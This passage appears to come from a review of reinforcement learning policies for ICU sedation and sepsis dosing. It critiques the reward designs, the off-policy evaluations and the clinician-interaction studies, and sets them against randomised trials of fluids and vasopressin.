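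When the team raised the BIS target from 40 to 60, the policy correctly stopped the pump, but the BIS unexpectedly stayed low in five of eight volunteers. One volunteer's BIS was still near 40 after ten minutes without propofol, although the drug model predicted that the volunteer should be almost awake. It rose sharply when a clinician spoke to the volunteer and shook their shoulder. The volunteer had apparently fallen into natural sleep, which lowers the BIS much as propofol does, and the policy could not distinguish between the two.

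### From an hour of anaesthesia to days of sedation

Patients in intensive care also sleep, but they differ from these volunteers in more important ways. Padmanabhan and colleagues note that surgery usually calls for moderate to deep sedation for a short time, while ventilated patients need lighter sedation for several days. Over days, propofol builds up in tissues that release it slowly, so patients take longer to wake after the infusion stops. They can also become used to the drug and need more of it. Staff often interrupt sedation once a day to limit both problems, and the next dose has to allow for the propofol still in the body.

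Critically ill patients also process drugs differently, because a failing heart, liver or kidney changes how the body distributes or removes them. Many also receive several other drugs that affect sedation or blood pressure. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that models like theirs describe a narrow, idealised population and fit the critically ill poorly, although these patients might gain the most from individual dosing.

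Muscle activity also distorts the BIS more under light sedation, because patients who are partly awake move their faces. A controller would respond to a false rise by giving more propofol. This would also be wrong if the patient was grimacing in pain, because propofol does not relieve pain.

Neckebroek, Ionescu and colleagues (2018) tested automatic sedation control without reinforcement learning in intensive care patients recovering from surgery. Their pilot study, *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation*, covered three control methods, all based on drug models. For longer sedation, reinforcement learning researchers have mostly used hospital records.

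### Propofol and fentanyl in MIMIC-IV

In *Patient-Specific Sedation Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2021) used the records of 1,757 patients who had received propofol and the painkiller fentanyl. They measured sedation with the Riker Sedation-Agitation Scale, on which 1 means unarousable, 4 calm and cooperative, and 7 dangerously agitated. They aimed to keep this score between 3 and 4 and the mean arterial pressure between 65 and 85 mm Hg.

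The state consists of 14 variables for each hour, including heart rate, blood pressure, ventilator settings, age and sex. It does not include the sedation score or the doses the patient is already receiving, so the policy chooses a sedative dose without a direct measure of how sedated the patient is. The action is the amount of each drug to give over the next hour.

The reward adds a term for sedation to one for blood pressure and subtracts 0.02 times the dose. For a measurement *x* with a target range from *L* to *U*, each term is

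2 / (1 + e^−(*x* − *L*)) − 2 / (1 + e^−(*x* − *U*)) − 1

The paper describes each term as close to 1 inside the range and negative outside it. This is correct for blood pressure in the middle of its range. But the sedation range is only one point wide, so the printed formula gives −0.51 at the ideal score of 3.5 and −0.86 at a score of 1. The blood pressure term can therefore vary about four times as much as the sedation term, even though the policy is meant to manage sedation.

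Two other design choices weaken the link between the reward and good care. The reward is zero unless the patient is closer to the target ranges than an hour earlier, so keeping a patient within both ranges brings no reward. The discount factor is 0.001, so outcomes beyond the next hour have almost no effect on the policy, and it can't account for propofol building up over days.

| Result in 351 test patients | Learned policy (predicted) | Clinicians (recorded) |
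|---|---|---|
| Time outside the sedation range | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| Time outside the blood pressure range | 17.8% | 44.7% |
| Average sedation score | 3.42 ± 0.07 | 3.47 ± 1.04 |
| Average blood pressure (mm Hg) | 75.0 ± 4.5 | 85.3 ± 28.4 |
| Average propofol dose (units not given) | 10.5 | 24.2 |

The paper reports these results as improvements of 8% for sedation and 26% for blood pressure, meaning percentage points of time in the target range. But the clinicians' figures are measured from patients, while the learned policy's figures depend on a neural network that predicts each patient's next state. Such predictions tend towards the average and vary much less than real patients do. Suppose a patient's score is 2 half the time and 5 the other half. The patient is never in the target range, but a network that predicts the average of 3.5 would put the patient there all the time. The very small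 spread of the predicted scores suggests that something like this happened. The researchers could have checked by running the clinicians' own doses through the same network. If these also appeared to keep patients in range, the apparent gain would come from the network, not the policy.

The results for dose and depth are also inconsistent. The policy gave less than half as much propofol, yet the predicted sedation was slightly deeper. Eghbali and colleagues call this reasonable, arguing that less drug leads to a lower score, but a lower score on this scale means deeper sedation.

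Part of the blood pressure result comes from the choice of target. The clinicians' average was 85.3, just above the upper limit, so many of their "errors" were probably pressures that most doctors would not treat. The study's gain is a predicted score on two targets, and its data cannot show any effect on survival because every patient survived.

### Ventilators and sedatives

Because deep sedation tends to prolong ventilation, some researchers have trained policies that manage the ventilator too. Prasad and colleagues (2017) built an early one. Liu and colleagues report that its state covered demographics, existing illnesses and vital signs from MIMIC-III, updated every ten minutes, and that the policy decided whether the patient should stay on the ventilator. The reward fell with each extra hour of ventilation and rose if the patient was stable after the tube came out. Unlike a BIS target,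 this reward includes something that patients and hospitals care about directly.

Yu, Ren and Dong (2020) trained a policy for both ventilation and sedative dosing. Their method, a supervised actor-critic, combines learning from rewards with imitating the doses that clinicians gave. The policy's agreement with clinicians is therefore not evidence of benefit, and the same is true of the sepsis policies that stay close to recorded doses.

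### Dexmedetomidine and delirium in Seoul

Delirium, a state of fluctuating confusion, is common in intensive care. The sedative dexmedetomidine may reduce the risk of delirium and suppresses breathing less than propofol does. An earlier policy aimed at preventing delirium only advised whether to raise, lower or maintain doses of propofol, midazolam and fentanyl. In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024) trained a policy that recommends a specific dose of dexmedetomidine every six hours.

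The training data came from 2,531 intensive care admissions at Seoul National University Hospital. The state has 35 variables, including vital signs, blood tests and other drugs. The policy chooses a dose between 0 and 1.5 µg/kg per hour in steps of 0.1. It receives −1 if delirium occurs and +1 at the end of a stay without it. This reward is based on an outcome that matters to patients, unlike a BIS target, but the policy's effect on delirium has only been estimated.

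The researchers evaluated the policy with fitted Q-evaluation, which uses a network to predict results, and weighted importance sampling, which reweights the records. They also tested it on 274 admissions in Salzburg, Austria.

| Hospital and method | Clinicians | Learned policy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, fitted Q-evaluation | −0.051 | 0.390 | – |
| Seoul, weighted importance sampling | 0.283 | −0.475 | 3.33 of 2,531 |
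| Salzburg, fitted Q-evaluation | −0.436 | 0.186 | – |
| Salzburg, weighted importance sampling | −0.251 | 0.923 | 8.00 of 274 |

In Seoul the methods disagree about which policy is better. The importance sampling result is nearly useless, since it depends on about three admissions and its interval runs from −3.197 to 1.222. The reward for a stay can't exceed 1, so the upper end of that interval is impossible.

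Fitted Q-evaluation gives an implausible estimate for the clinicians, although it looks more precise than importance sampling. In Seoul, 68% of the patients had no delirium and 32% did, so the clinicians' average should be around 0.36 before discounting. Importance sampling gives a plausible 0.283, and its estimates ranged from 0.270 to 0.292 across the five test sets. Fitted Q-evaluation gives −0.051, and its estimates ranged from −0.570 to 0.436. If we compare the learned policy's 0.390 with 0.283 instead, its advantage shrinks from 0.441 to 0.107, which would correspond to about 5 fewer cases of delirium per 100 patients instead of 22. Even this smaller advantage depends on fitted Q-evaluation, which produced the 0.390.

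The Salzburg results favour the policy under both methods, but the researchers defined delirium differently there. In Seoul, they identified it from a bedside test, psychiatric diagnoses, drug treatment and doctors' notes. Of these, the Salzburg records contained only drug treatment, including clonidine, which doctors also use as a sedative. By this definition, 61% of the Salzburg patients had delirium, almost twice the share in Seoul.

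Lee and colleagues chose dexmedetomidine because it may prevent delirium, but their policy recommended much less of it than clinicians gave. For patients who developed delirium, clinicians gave an average of 0.236 µg/kg per hour and the policy recommended 0.117. High doses may do harm, or the result may reflect confounding by indication, since agitated patients receive more sedative and agitation is often an early sign of delirium. The researchers adjusted their weights for six possible confounders but acknowledge that others may remain. They conclude that the policy needs further evaluation on larger datasets before any prospective study.

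### Targets that respond within minutes

Researchers can directly test how well a sedation policy holds a target, so they don't have to rely on such estimates. The BIS responds to a change in propofol within minutes, and a reading every five seconds gives 720 measurements per patient per hour. In Moore and colleagues' study, the percentage of time spent within 5 points of the target had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between volunteers. With that much variation, a trial could detect a 10-point difference between two controllers with about a dozen people in each group. In septic shock, a trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group to detect a fall in mortality from 42% to 37%. Both figures assume the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference. Critically ill patients would vary more than healthy students, but the sedation trial would still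 need far fewer people.

Surgical teams have already run trials of this kind for other forms of automatic control. In *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 180 surgical patients to propofol with or without automatic feedback from the BIS. The main outcome was a score for how closely and steadily the system held the BIS to its target, and feedback did better, as the title indicates. Researchers could test a learned sedation policy in the same way, comparing it with a PID controller and a clinician.

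Success on that test would not show whether patients benefit. Moore and colleagues note that no study has linked particular values of these control scores to better clinical outcomes. A controller that held a ventilated patient at a BIS of 40 for three days would earn a perfect score if the target was 40, but the patient would face a higher risk of delirium and probably more days on the ventilator. Another controller could hold a sensible target and earn an equally good BIS score while letting blood pressure fall, so that staff had to raise the norepinephrine.

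Researchers can measure blood pressure in the same short trials, since it also responds within minutes. Delirium and days on the ventilator take much longer to measure and depend on many things besides the dose. Detecting a fall in delirium from the 32% seen in Seoul to 27% would take about 1,300 patients in each group, nearly as many as the sepsis trial.

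## How intensive care doctors judge and use the recommendations

Clinicians can examine a learned policy's advice before anyone acts on it. In some studies they looked for mistakes in the recommendations, and in others they could see the recommendations while prescribing. Nearly all of this work concerns the AI Clinician, and the system's developers at Imperial College London did much of it.

### Simulated patients and their case notes

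Researchers can use the AI Clinician's table of transitions to simulate how a patient would fare on the recommended doses. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the model from the published code using 20,090 admissions from MIMIC-III and compared its simulations with patients' vital signs and case notes. They looked for advice that was far more aggressive than normal practice and for patients who did much worse than the model predicted. One of the four authors is a physician, and the paper does not describe a wider panel of clinicians.

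One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Clinicians most often gave patients in her state no vasopressor and about 30 mL of fluid over four hours, just enough to keep the drip open. The policy recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg/kg/min, although a scan had shown signs of fluid in her lungs. In most of the simulations she then left intensive care while still on the vasopressor, which doctors would not allow.

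Only six patients in that state had received the recommended aggressive dose, and all six survived, which gives it a value of +100. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 148 survived, which gives +84. But six survivors out of six are compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from 54% to 100%.

The other patient had collapsed because of a large lung tumour. He, his family and his doctors later decided against further aggressive treatment, and he died. In all five simulations, he was alive after 90 days on small amounts of fluid and vasopressor, which could not have treated the cancer.

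Ji and colleagues also checked the whole dataset, because two odd cases are weak evidence, as the dispute over Jeter and colleagues' patient showed. They examined the 100 states in which clinicians had most rarely chosen the policy's recommended dose, giving it about six times per state on average. Clinicians usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended one in 87, and a high dose in 49. The 100 states covered about a quarter of the training data.

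The simulations also had a general problem with discharging patients who were still on a vasopressor. This happened in 52.8% of simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, compared with 4.9% of recorded ones. Part of the cause is that the data stop after 20 steps. If a patient was still in intensive care at that point, the model treats the stay as ending there and attaches the eventual outcome. A patient who was on a high dose at the cut-off and recovered a week later therefore appears to have gone straight from a high dose to survival.

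The AI Clinician's developers tested the table by simulating clinicians' treatment, and the simulated mortality almost exactly matched real mortality. But Ji and colleagues found that simulated stays under the same treatment ended too early. A model can therefore match the average death rate while getting the course of illness wrong.

### Four kinds of unsafe dose

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, listed dangerous decisions and counted how often clinicians and the AI Clinician made them. They based the list on the literature and expert opinion, and expert clinicians refined it over several rounds. Three of the six authors had also developed the AI Clinician. Two of the scenarios on the list use central venous pressure, which is measured in a large vein near the heart and roughly indicates how full the circulation is.

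| Situation | Dose defined as unsafe | Times the situation arose | Clinicians gave that dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pressure below 55 mm Hg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| Mean pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Mean pressure 55 or lower, central venous pressure 5 or lower | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Mean pressure 75 or higher, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated, central venous pressure 15 or higher | More than 240 mL of fluid per hour | 9,409 | 37% |

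In three scenarios, the AI Clinician chose the unsafe dose less often than clinicians. In the third row of the table, the difference was not statistically significant. Across all 984,269 data points, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions and the AI Clinician made 20,079, a difference of about 1.4 per 1,000.

Most of the clinicians' unsafe decisions come from the first scenario, untreated low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to have lower SOFA scores and lactate levels, and were less likely to be sedated. They suggest that doctors tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some of the other patients were probably dying and no longer receiving active treatment, although the researchers tried to exclude such cases. High doses can also be deliberate, because some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure.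 The study counted broken rules but did not examine whether the patients came to harm.

The researchers then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points, chosen by trial and error, for every unsafe decision in the records. The new policy made 18,929 unsafe decisions, 12% fewer than clinicians. One likely reason so many remained is that this type of policy gives the same advice for every patient in a state, even though their blood pressures can differ. A simple rule blocking these doses would have prevented every unsafe decision.

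Festor and colleagues also report that the penalty only slightly reduced the policy's estimated value, from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for clinicians. These figures are not credible, because on the original scale of ±100 a value of 0 means that half of the patients died, and fewer than a fifth of the AI Clinician's MIMIC-III patients did.

The four scenarios cover only extreme doses, so they miss the kind of advice that worried Ji and colleagues. The 848 mL recommended for the heart surgery patient is 212 mL per hour, below the limit of 240, and her vasopressor dose was far below 0.65, so the advice would have passed all four tests. The authors acknowledge other gaps, such as giving rapid fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs.

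### How far advice moves a prescription

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured how much advice changes the doses doctors choose. In the study, 86 intensive care doctors each reviewed 16 cases on a computer and entered a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor for each case. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with a list of the variables that had influenced it most. The table gives the average change from the doses chosen without advice.

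| Information shown | Change in fluid (mL per hour) | Change in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

A change of 90 mL per hour adds up to 360 mL over one of the AI Clinician's four-hour steps, which is enough to matter. Only the changes with AI advice were statistically significant. The AI's doses were different from the other doctors' doses, so this does not mean that the doctors trusted the AI more than they trusted their colleagues. The figures also count changes in either direction, so they do not show how much closer the doctors came to the advice.

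The explanations made no clear difference. Doctors rated them at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and those who rated them higher did not follow the advice more closely. Some said that the listed variables made no physiological sense. Years of experience and general attitude to AI also had little to do with how closely doctors followed the recommendations.

Doctors' prescriptions became more alike when the suggested dose was lower than they would normally give, but more varied when it was higher. Since the AI Clinician tends to recommend more vasopressor than doctors give, it could increase the variation in vasopressor doses.

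### Accepting part of the advice

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied how doctors reach a decision, which average doses do not show. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, they asked 24 clinicians from a US hospital system to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients whose records came from MIMIC-IV. Fifteen were senior physicians, and the others were physicians in specialist training or advanced practice providers, who also make treatment decisions. The researchers had rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer data and chose cases in which its advice differed from what most doctors had done.

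The participants chose whether to raise, lower or leave unchanged each of two treatments. They first treated a patient without advice, then one with a plain recommendation, one with an explanation of the patient's state, and one with a chart comparing five possible treatments. Their choices matched the AI's for both treatments in 42% of decisions with advice and 33% without it. This difference could easily be due to chance, because there were only 24 decisions for each type of display. The researchers had also selected cases with disagreement, so the 42% is not a general acceptance rate.

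From the recordings, the researchers identified four patterns of behaviour:

- Seven clinicians ignored the advice in all their decisions.
- Twelve negotiated, for example by accepting the vasopressor but not the fluid, or by delaying one of the treatments.
- Three either followed the whole recommendation or made the decision themselves.
- Two accepted at least part of the advice every time.

The advice had no influence on 45 of the 72 decisions made with it, and clinicians changed their minds to match it completely in only 12. Those who negotiated were more willing to follow unexpected advice if the patient seemed stable. In a hospital, such a policy might therefore have the most influence on the care of stable patients, who need the least help.

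Explanations again affected opinions more than decisions. Clinicians found the advice more useful when it came with an explanation, but the chart of alternatives made the cases seem harder. Many of their objections concerned the design choices described earlier. One clinician compared a recommended 75 mL over four hours to "sprinkling water" on the patient. Several would not commit to a risky treatment for four hours without checking its effect. Eleven wanted to gather bedside information that the model doesn't have, for instance by raising the patient's legs to see whether more blood returning to the heart improved the circulation.

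*Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management* (Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues, 2024) found similar reactions in interviews with doctors and nurses in London. The interviewers showed them the AI Clinician's advice for one patient whose blood pressure was already well above target. The AI Clinician recommended about a third of the vasopressor dose she was receiving, but a senior nurse could not see why she needed any. A newly qualified doctor would follow the advice on a night shift only if it seemed sensible and matched the doctor's own view. Advice used this way may reassure a doctor but rarely changes the treatment.

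Clinicians' acceptance of AI advice may depend on the task. In a small part of *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians were sceptical of AI advice on routine first steps in sepsis, such as the initial fluid, but more open to it for harder decisions, including later fluid and the choice of vasopressor.

### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliably doctors catch unsafe dosing advice from an AI. In a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse, 38 intensive care doctors each treated six patients, choosing doses before and after seeing the AI's advice. The researchers had written this advice themselves, and for two of the six patients they deliberately made it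 unsafe, with an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both treatments.

Doctors were asked whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it. They said yes for 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also includes doctors who did not stop the dose but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. That colleague would probably have stopped it, but the experiment did not test this.

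The scripted nurse then tried to talk doctors out of their decisions. Two of the 38, both junior, accepted an unsafe dose they had stopped.

Unsafe advice could influence doctors even when they recognised it as unsafe. Their vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were further from what doctors would normally give, which left more room for change. As a share of the gap between the doctor's initial dose and the advised dose, the change did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The doctors who moved most towards unsafe doses tended to ask for a second opinion.

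Doctors would probably catch a smaller share of less obvious mistakes. Unsafe advice might also be much rarer than in the experiment. If 50 out of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, then at the rates observed here doctors would stop about 42 of them, miss 8 and also stop about 276 safe ones. Most of the recommendations they stopped would then be safe, and they might begin to treat disagreement with the machine as routine.

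Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed where 19 of the same doctors looked. They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations on average, compared with 704 when it was safe). Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The doctors did not clearly pay more attention to any of the four explanations beside it, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference. This gives little support to the idea that explanations help doctors catch unsafe advice.

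### Agreement with experts

These studies do not show whether doctors or the policy made better decisions, because nobody knows the right dose for the patients involved. The doctors often disagreed with each other. Without advice, Sivaraman's participants agreed with the majority of senior physicians only 63% of the time.

A policy can do better than experts only when it disagrees with them. Suppose it agrees with a panel of experts on 80 of 100 patients. Its advice for the other 20 might be better in 15 cases and worse in 5, or the reverse. The agreement rate is 80% either way, and the experts would probably prefer their own choice in all 20 cases.

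Some objections to a policy are stronger than others. A doctor who rejects an early vasopressor because guidelines begin with fluid may be wrong, since the evidence for that order is very weak. Ji and colleagues identified a stronger objection when they found that the model predicts many patients will leave intensive care while still on high doses of vasopressor, which contradicts what happens in hospitals. Expert review is most useful for finding errors of this kind. It can give good reasons to distrust a policy, but passing the review does not show that patients would live longer.

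### Judging the doctor and the policy together

Off-policy estimates assume that patients receive exactly what the policy recommends. In practice, a doctor would accept some doses, reject others and change the rest, so the outcome depends on both the policy and the doctor. For example, if a hypothetical policy disagreed with doctors about 1,000 patients, following its advice every time would save 60 who would otherwise die and kill 40 who would otherwise live.

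| What doctors do | Saved | Killed | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow all the advice | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Reject 83% of harmful and 29% of helpful advice | 43 | 7 | 36 |
| Reject 83% of both | 10 | 7 | 3 |

In the second row, which uses the rates from the simulated ward, doctors and the policy do better together than the policy would alone. But the safe advice in that experiment was not meant to be better than normal care. New and helpful advice might look as strange to doctors as harmful advice does, in which case the third row is more realistic. Festor and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the simulation study, writing that doctors will have to separate new but superior advice from harmful advice, possibly without an explanation.

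Policies are also harder to evaluate when doctors accept only part of a recommendation. The AI Clinician often recommends a small dose of vasopressor together with less fluid. A doctor who adds the vasopressor but still gives the usual fluid has chosen a combination that neither the policy nor the doctor would have chosen alone, and the policy's estimated value does not apply to it. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore argue that studies should record partial and delayed acceptance. They also describe a circular problem in which clinicians want good evidence before they follow the advice, but a study cannot produce that evidence unless they follow it.

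### The AI Clinician in London hospitals

Imperial College London planned two non-randomised bedside studies. An ethics committee gave the first, *AI Clinician XP1*, a favourable opinion in January 2022. According to its registration, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, the researchers would connect the software to patient records at two National Health Service (NHS) trusts and run it in shadow mode, without showing its advice to the doctors on duty. They expected to include 15 patients.

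The registration also includes an estimate that the system could reduce mortality by 10% in relative terms, a much smaller benefit than the values in the original paper implied. In the eRI, a 10% reduction would lower mortality from 16.4% to about 14.8%, whereas the policy's estimated value there implied that at most 8% of patients would die.

The second study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, was designed to show live recommendations on bedside computers in four intensive care units. According to its registration, researchers in the first study had presented batches of patient data to off-duty doctors. XP2 was planned for February to June 2023, according to Syfrah (2023), a site that copies trial registrations. Doctors would record whether each recommended dose seemed appropriate, whether they would change their prescription, and whether they would intervene if a machine were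 about to give the dose. The study would also log technical failures, delays and missing data.

Such studies can reveal problems that don't show up in stored records, such as a live system having to wait for blood test results. Both studies also exclude patients admitted for planned surgery, who often receive preventive antibiotics without having sepsis. Ji and colleagues' heart surgery patient may have entered the training data because of such antibiotics. Neither study has a comparison group, so neither can show whether the advice improves survival. XP2 was meant to prepare for a large randomised trial that could test this.

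Neither study appears to have published results by late 2026. Copies of the registrations list XP1 as enrolling and XP2 as not yet enrolling, but the entries date from 2023 and may be out of date. The OVISS researchers have called for randomised trials before clinicians use their vasopressin rule.

No learned policy for dosing sedatives, vasopressors or fluids in intensive care appears to have been in routine use by late 2026, and the research reviewed here mentions none that a regulator had authorised. A search of regulators' databases would be stronger evidence, because a commercial product could have been authorised without a research paper. Sivaraman and colleagues noted in 2023 that, under US Food and Drug Administration guidance, systems like the AI Clinician should be regulated as medical devices.

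Recent reviews also report that research in the field has mostly used stored patient records. A table in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* marks several published policies, including Yu, Ren and Dong's for ventilation and sedation, as "Retrospective evaluation only". *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* considers decision support appropriate at this stage but calls for stronger evidence before any system doses fluid unsupervised. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) similarly proposes requiring more evidence for systems whose actions are more immediate and irreversible.

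## Randomised trials of the treatments that the policies favour

No trial appears to have randomly assigned intensive care patients to doses of fluids, vasopressors or sedatives advised by a reinforcement learning policy. None appears to be registered either, although a small trial would be easy to miss if its registration did not mention the method. The AI Clinician's bedside studies in London and the propofol study in volunteers have no comparison group. The closest trial is a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic. According to FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, software in the hospital's electronic records will randomise about 300 adults to early or standard vasopressin. However, the pilot bases the timing on the norepinephrine dose, not on a learned rule.

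Several large trials have tested the general changes that the sepsis policies tend to recommend: less fluid, earlier vasopressors and earlier vasopressin. Randomisation prevents confounding by indication, so these trials can show whether such a change helps the average patient, but not whether a policy picks the right patients for it.

### Less fluid and earlier vasopressors

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, on average. The CLOVERS trial, published in 2023, tested a similar change in 1,563 adults at 60 US medical centres (VUMC News, *Study of two sepsis interventions finds identical outcomes*, 2023). The patients still had low blood pressure after one to three litres of fluid. For the next 24 hours, one group received little further fluid and started vasopressors early, while the other received more fluid first. The first group's median fluid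 volume over that period was about 2.1 litres lower.

By day 90, 14.0% of the restricted-fluid group and 14.9% of the other group had died before going home. The difference of 0.9 percentage points favoured less fluid, with a 95% interval from 4.4 points in favour of less fluid to 2.6 points against it. That interval is too wide to call the outcomes identical, since the trial could have missed a difference of a few points in either direction. Matthew Semler of Vanderbilt University Medical Center told VUMC News that restoring blood pressure quickly may matter more than how doctors do it. The result is consistent with his view, but the trial did not compare fast with slow correction.

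In the eRI, the AI Clinician's estimated value implied that mortality would fall from 16.4% to 8% or less. At the most favourable end of the CLOVERS confidence interval, mortality falls from about 14.9% to 10.5%, a relative reduction of 30%. Giving everyone less fluid and earlier vasopressors is therefore very unlikely to halve mortality. Most of the policy's estimated benefit would have to come from choosing the right treatment for each patient, or from treating patients better after the first day.

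Peake, Macdonald and Howe studied much the same question in the ARISE FLUIDS trial, reported in *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, June 2026). They randomised 1,000 adults who came to an emergency department with septic shock, and analysed 963 of them. The assigned treatment lasted between 6 and 24 hours.

| Result | Less fluid, early vasopressors | More fluid, later vasopressors |
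|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 481 | 482 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital by day 90 | 76 | 76 |
| Middle half of patients (days) | 55 to 83 | 55 to 82 |
| Pulmonary oedema | 0.6% | 5.0% |

The early vasopressor group received about 1.1 litres less fluid in the first 24 hours (interval 0.85 to 1.4), roughly half the difference between the groups in CLOVERS. The share of patients who received a vasopressor was 18.9 percentage points higher. The estimated difference in the main outcome was zero days, with an interval from 2.7 days fewer to 2.7 days more.

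This outcome combines survival with recovery. A patient who goes home after two weeks and stays there scores 76, and one who dies in hospital without ever leaving scores 0. Three-quarters of each group scored 55 or more, so at most a quarter of either group died this way. But the median is not very sensitive to deaths, because the patient in the middle of the ranking survives in both groups. If mortality had been five percentage points higher in one group, its median would have dropped by only about one to two and a half days, which is within the interval. Comparing deaths directly would not be very precise either, because at a mortality of about 14%, as in CLOVERS, the 95% interval for a trial of this size extends about 4.4 percentage points either side of the observed difference.

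The clearest difference was in pulmonary oedema, or fluid in the lungs, which affected about 3 patients in the early vasopressor group and 24 in the other. Staff knew how much fluid each patient had received, which may have influenced how readily they diagnosed it. Still, the difference is large, and doctors would expect it from the extra fluid. It supports the AI Clinician's general preference for less fluid on safety grounds, even without a gain in survival. If a policy's reward depends only on survival, avoiding a complication that patients recover from does not increase it.

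One emergency physician who rated the paper for a McMaster University service noted that the fluid group did not receive the 30 mL/kg that US rules require, so the trial does not compare early vasopressors with the full US protocol. Another mentioned the researchers' concern that starting a vasopressor early may commit patients to intensive care unnecessarily, but thought that patients this ill would probably all need intensive care anyway. If early vasopressors do cause unnecessary admissions, policies trained only on intensive care records cannot learn this, because every patient in those records had already been admitted.

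### Adding vasopressin to norepinephrine

The first trials of vasopressin tested whether to give it at all. VASST (Russell, 2008) compared it with norepinephrine in 778 patients with septic shock who were already on vasopressors. Staff did not know which drug they were giving. According to Critical Care Reviews, a website that summarises intensive care trials, one group received 0.01 to 0.03 units of vasopressin per minute and the other 5 to 15 micrograms of norepinephrine per minute.

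After 28 days, 35.4% of the vasopressin group and 39.3% of the norepinephrine group had died. The confidence interval for this difference of 3.9 percentage points runs from about 11 points in favour of vasopressin to 3 points against it. Among patients with less severe shock, a subgroup defined in advance, mortality was 26.5% in the vasopressin group and 35.7% in the norepinephrine group.

That subgroup is one of the main reasons to think that earlier vasopressin might work. Its patients were receiving less than 15 micrograms of norepinephrine per minute, or about 0.21 µg/kg/min for a 70 kg person. This is almost the same as the median norepinephrine dose at which the learned OVISS rule starts vasopressin (0.20). But the evidence that vasopressin worked better in mild than in severe shock was weak (P = 0.10 for the difference between subgroups). The trial also compared drugs, rather than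 early and late use of vasopressin in the same kind of patient.

VANISH, published in 2016, used vasopressin earlier and at a higher dose than VASST. According to a later study, *Vasopressin versus norepinephrine in septic shock*, VANISH found no difference in kidney injury or mortality, but less use of dialysis and similar support with vasopressin. The review *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* notes that VANISH tested vasopressin as a replacement for norepinephrine, whereas VASST tested it as an addition. The learned rule also adds vasopressin to norepinephrine, so VANISH tests its advice less directly than VASST does.

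### Starting vasopressin at 0.1 or at 0.4

VASSPR, a trial by the US hospital group Intermountain Health, tested timing directly. *JAMA* published its results in October 2026, 19 months after publishing OVISS. The trial took place in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, ranging from a large teaching hospital to community hospitals with four intensive care beds.

Each hospital followed one of two strategies for a month, then switched to the other, with the starting strategy chosen at random. Under one strategy, clinicians were advised to add vasopressin once the total dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 µg/kg/min in norepinephrine equivalents. Under the other, the threshold was 0.4 µg/kg/min. Patients stayed in the group for the month in which they started a vasopressor, whatever treatment they later received.

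A patient whose norepinephrine peaks at 0.25 would get vasopressin in a low-threshold month but not in a high-threshold month. A patient who needs 0.6 would get it in either, but earlier in a low-threshold month. The trial includes both patients in its results, along with a patient who recovers at 0.05 and never qualifies. It therefore avoids the error of comparing early and late starts while leaving out everyone who recovered without the drug.

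The hospitals made the assigned strategy easy to follow. According to the *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial, a doctor could order norepinephrine and vasopressin together, and the nurse would start vasopressin at a fixed 0.03 units per minute when the threshold was reached. If the vasopressin order was missing, the software could display a reminder. Doctors could still choose another starting dose or omit the drug.

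Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reports that the trial included 3,959 adults between February 2024 and July 2025 and found no significant difference in survival or recovery over 28 days. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports that earlier vasopressin improved neither mortality nor other outcomes. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too weakly, was slightly more common in the early group, but this did not significantly affect the outcomes that matter to patients. The OVISS reward has no term for this complication, so the rule could have learned to avoid it only through its effect on survival and the other rewarded measures.

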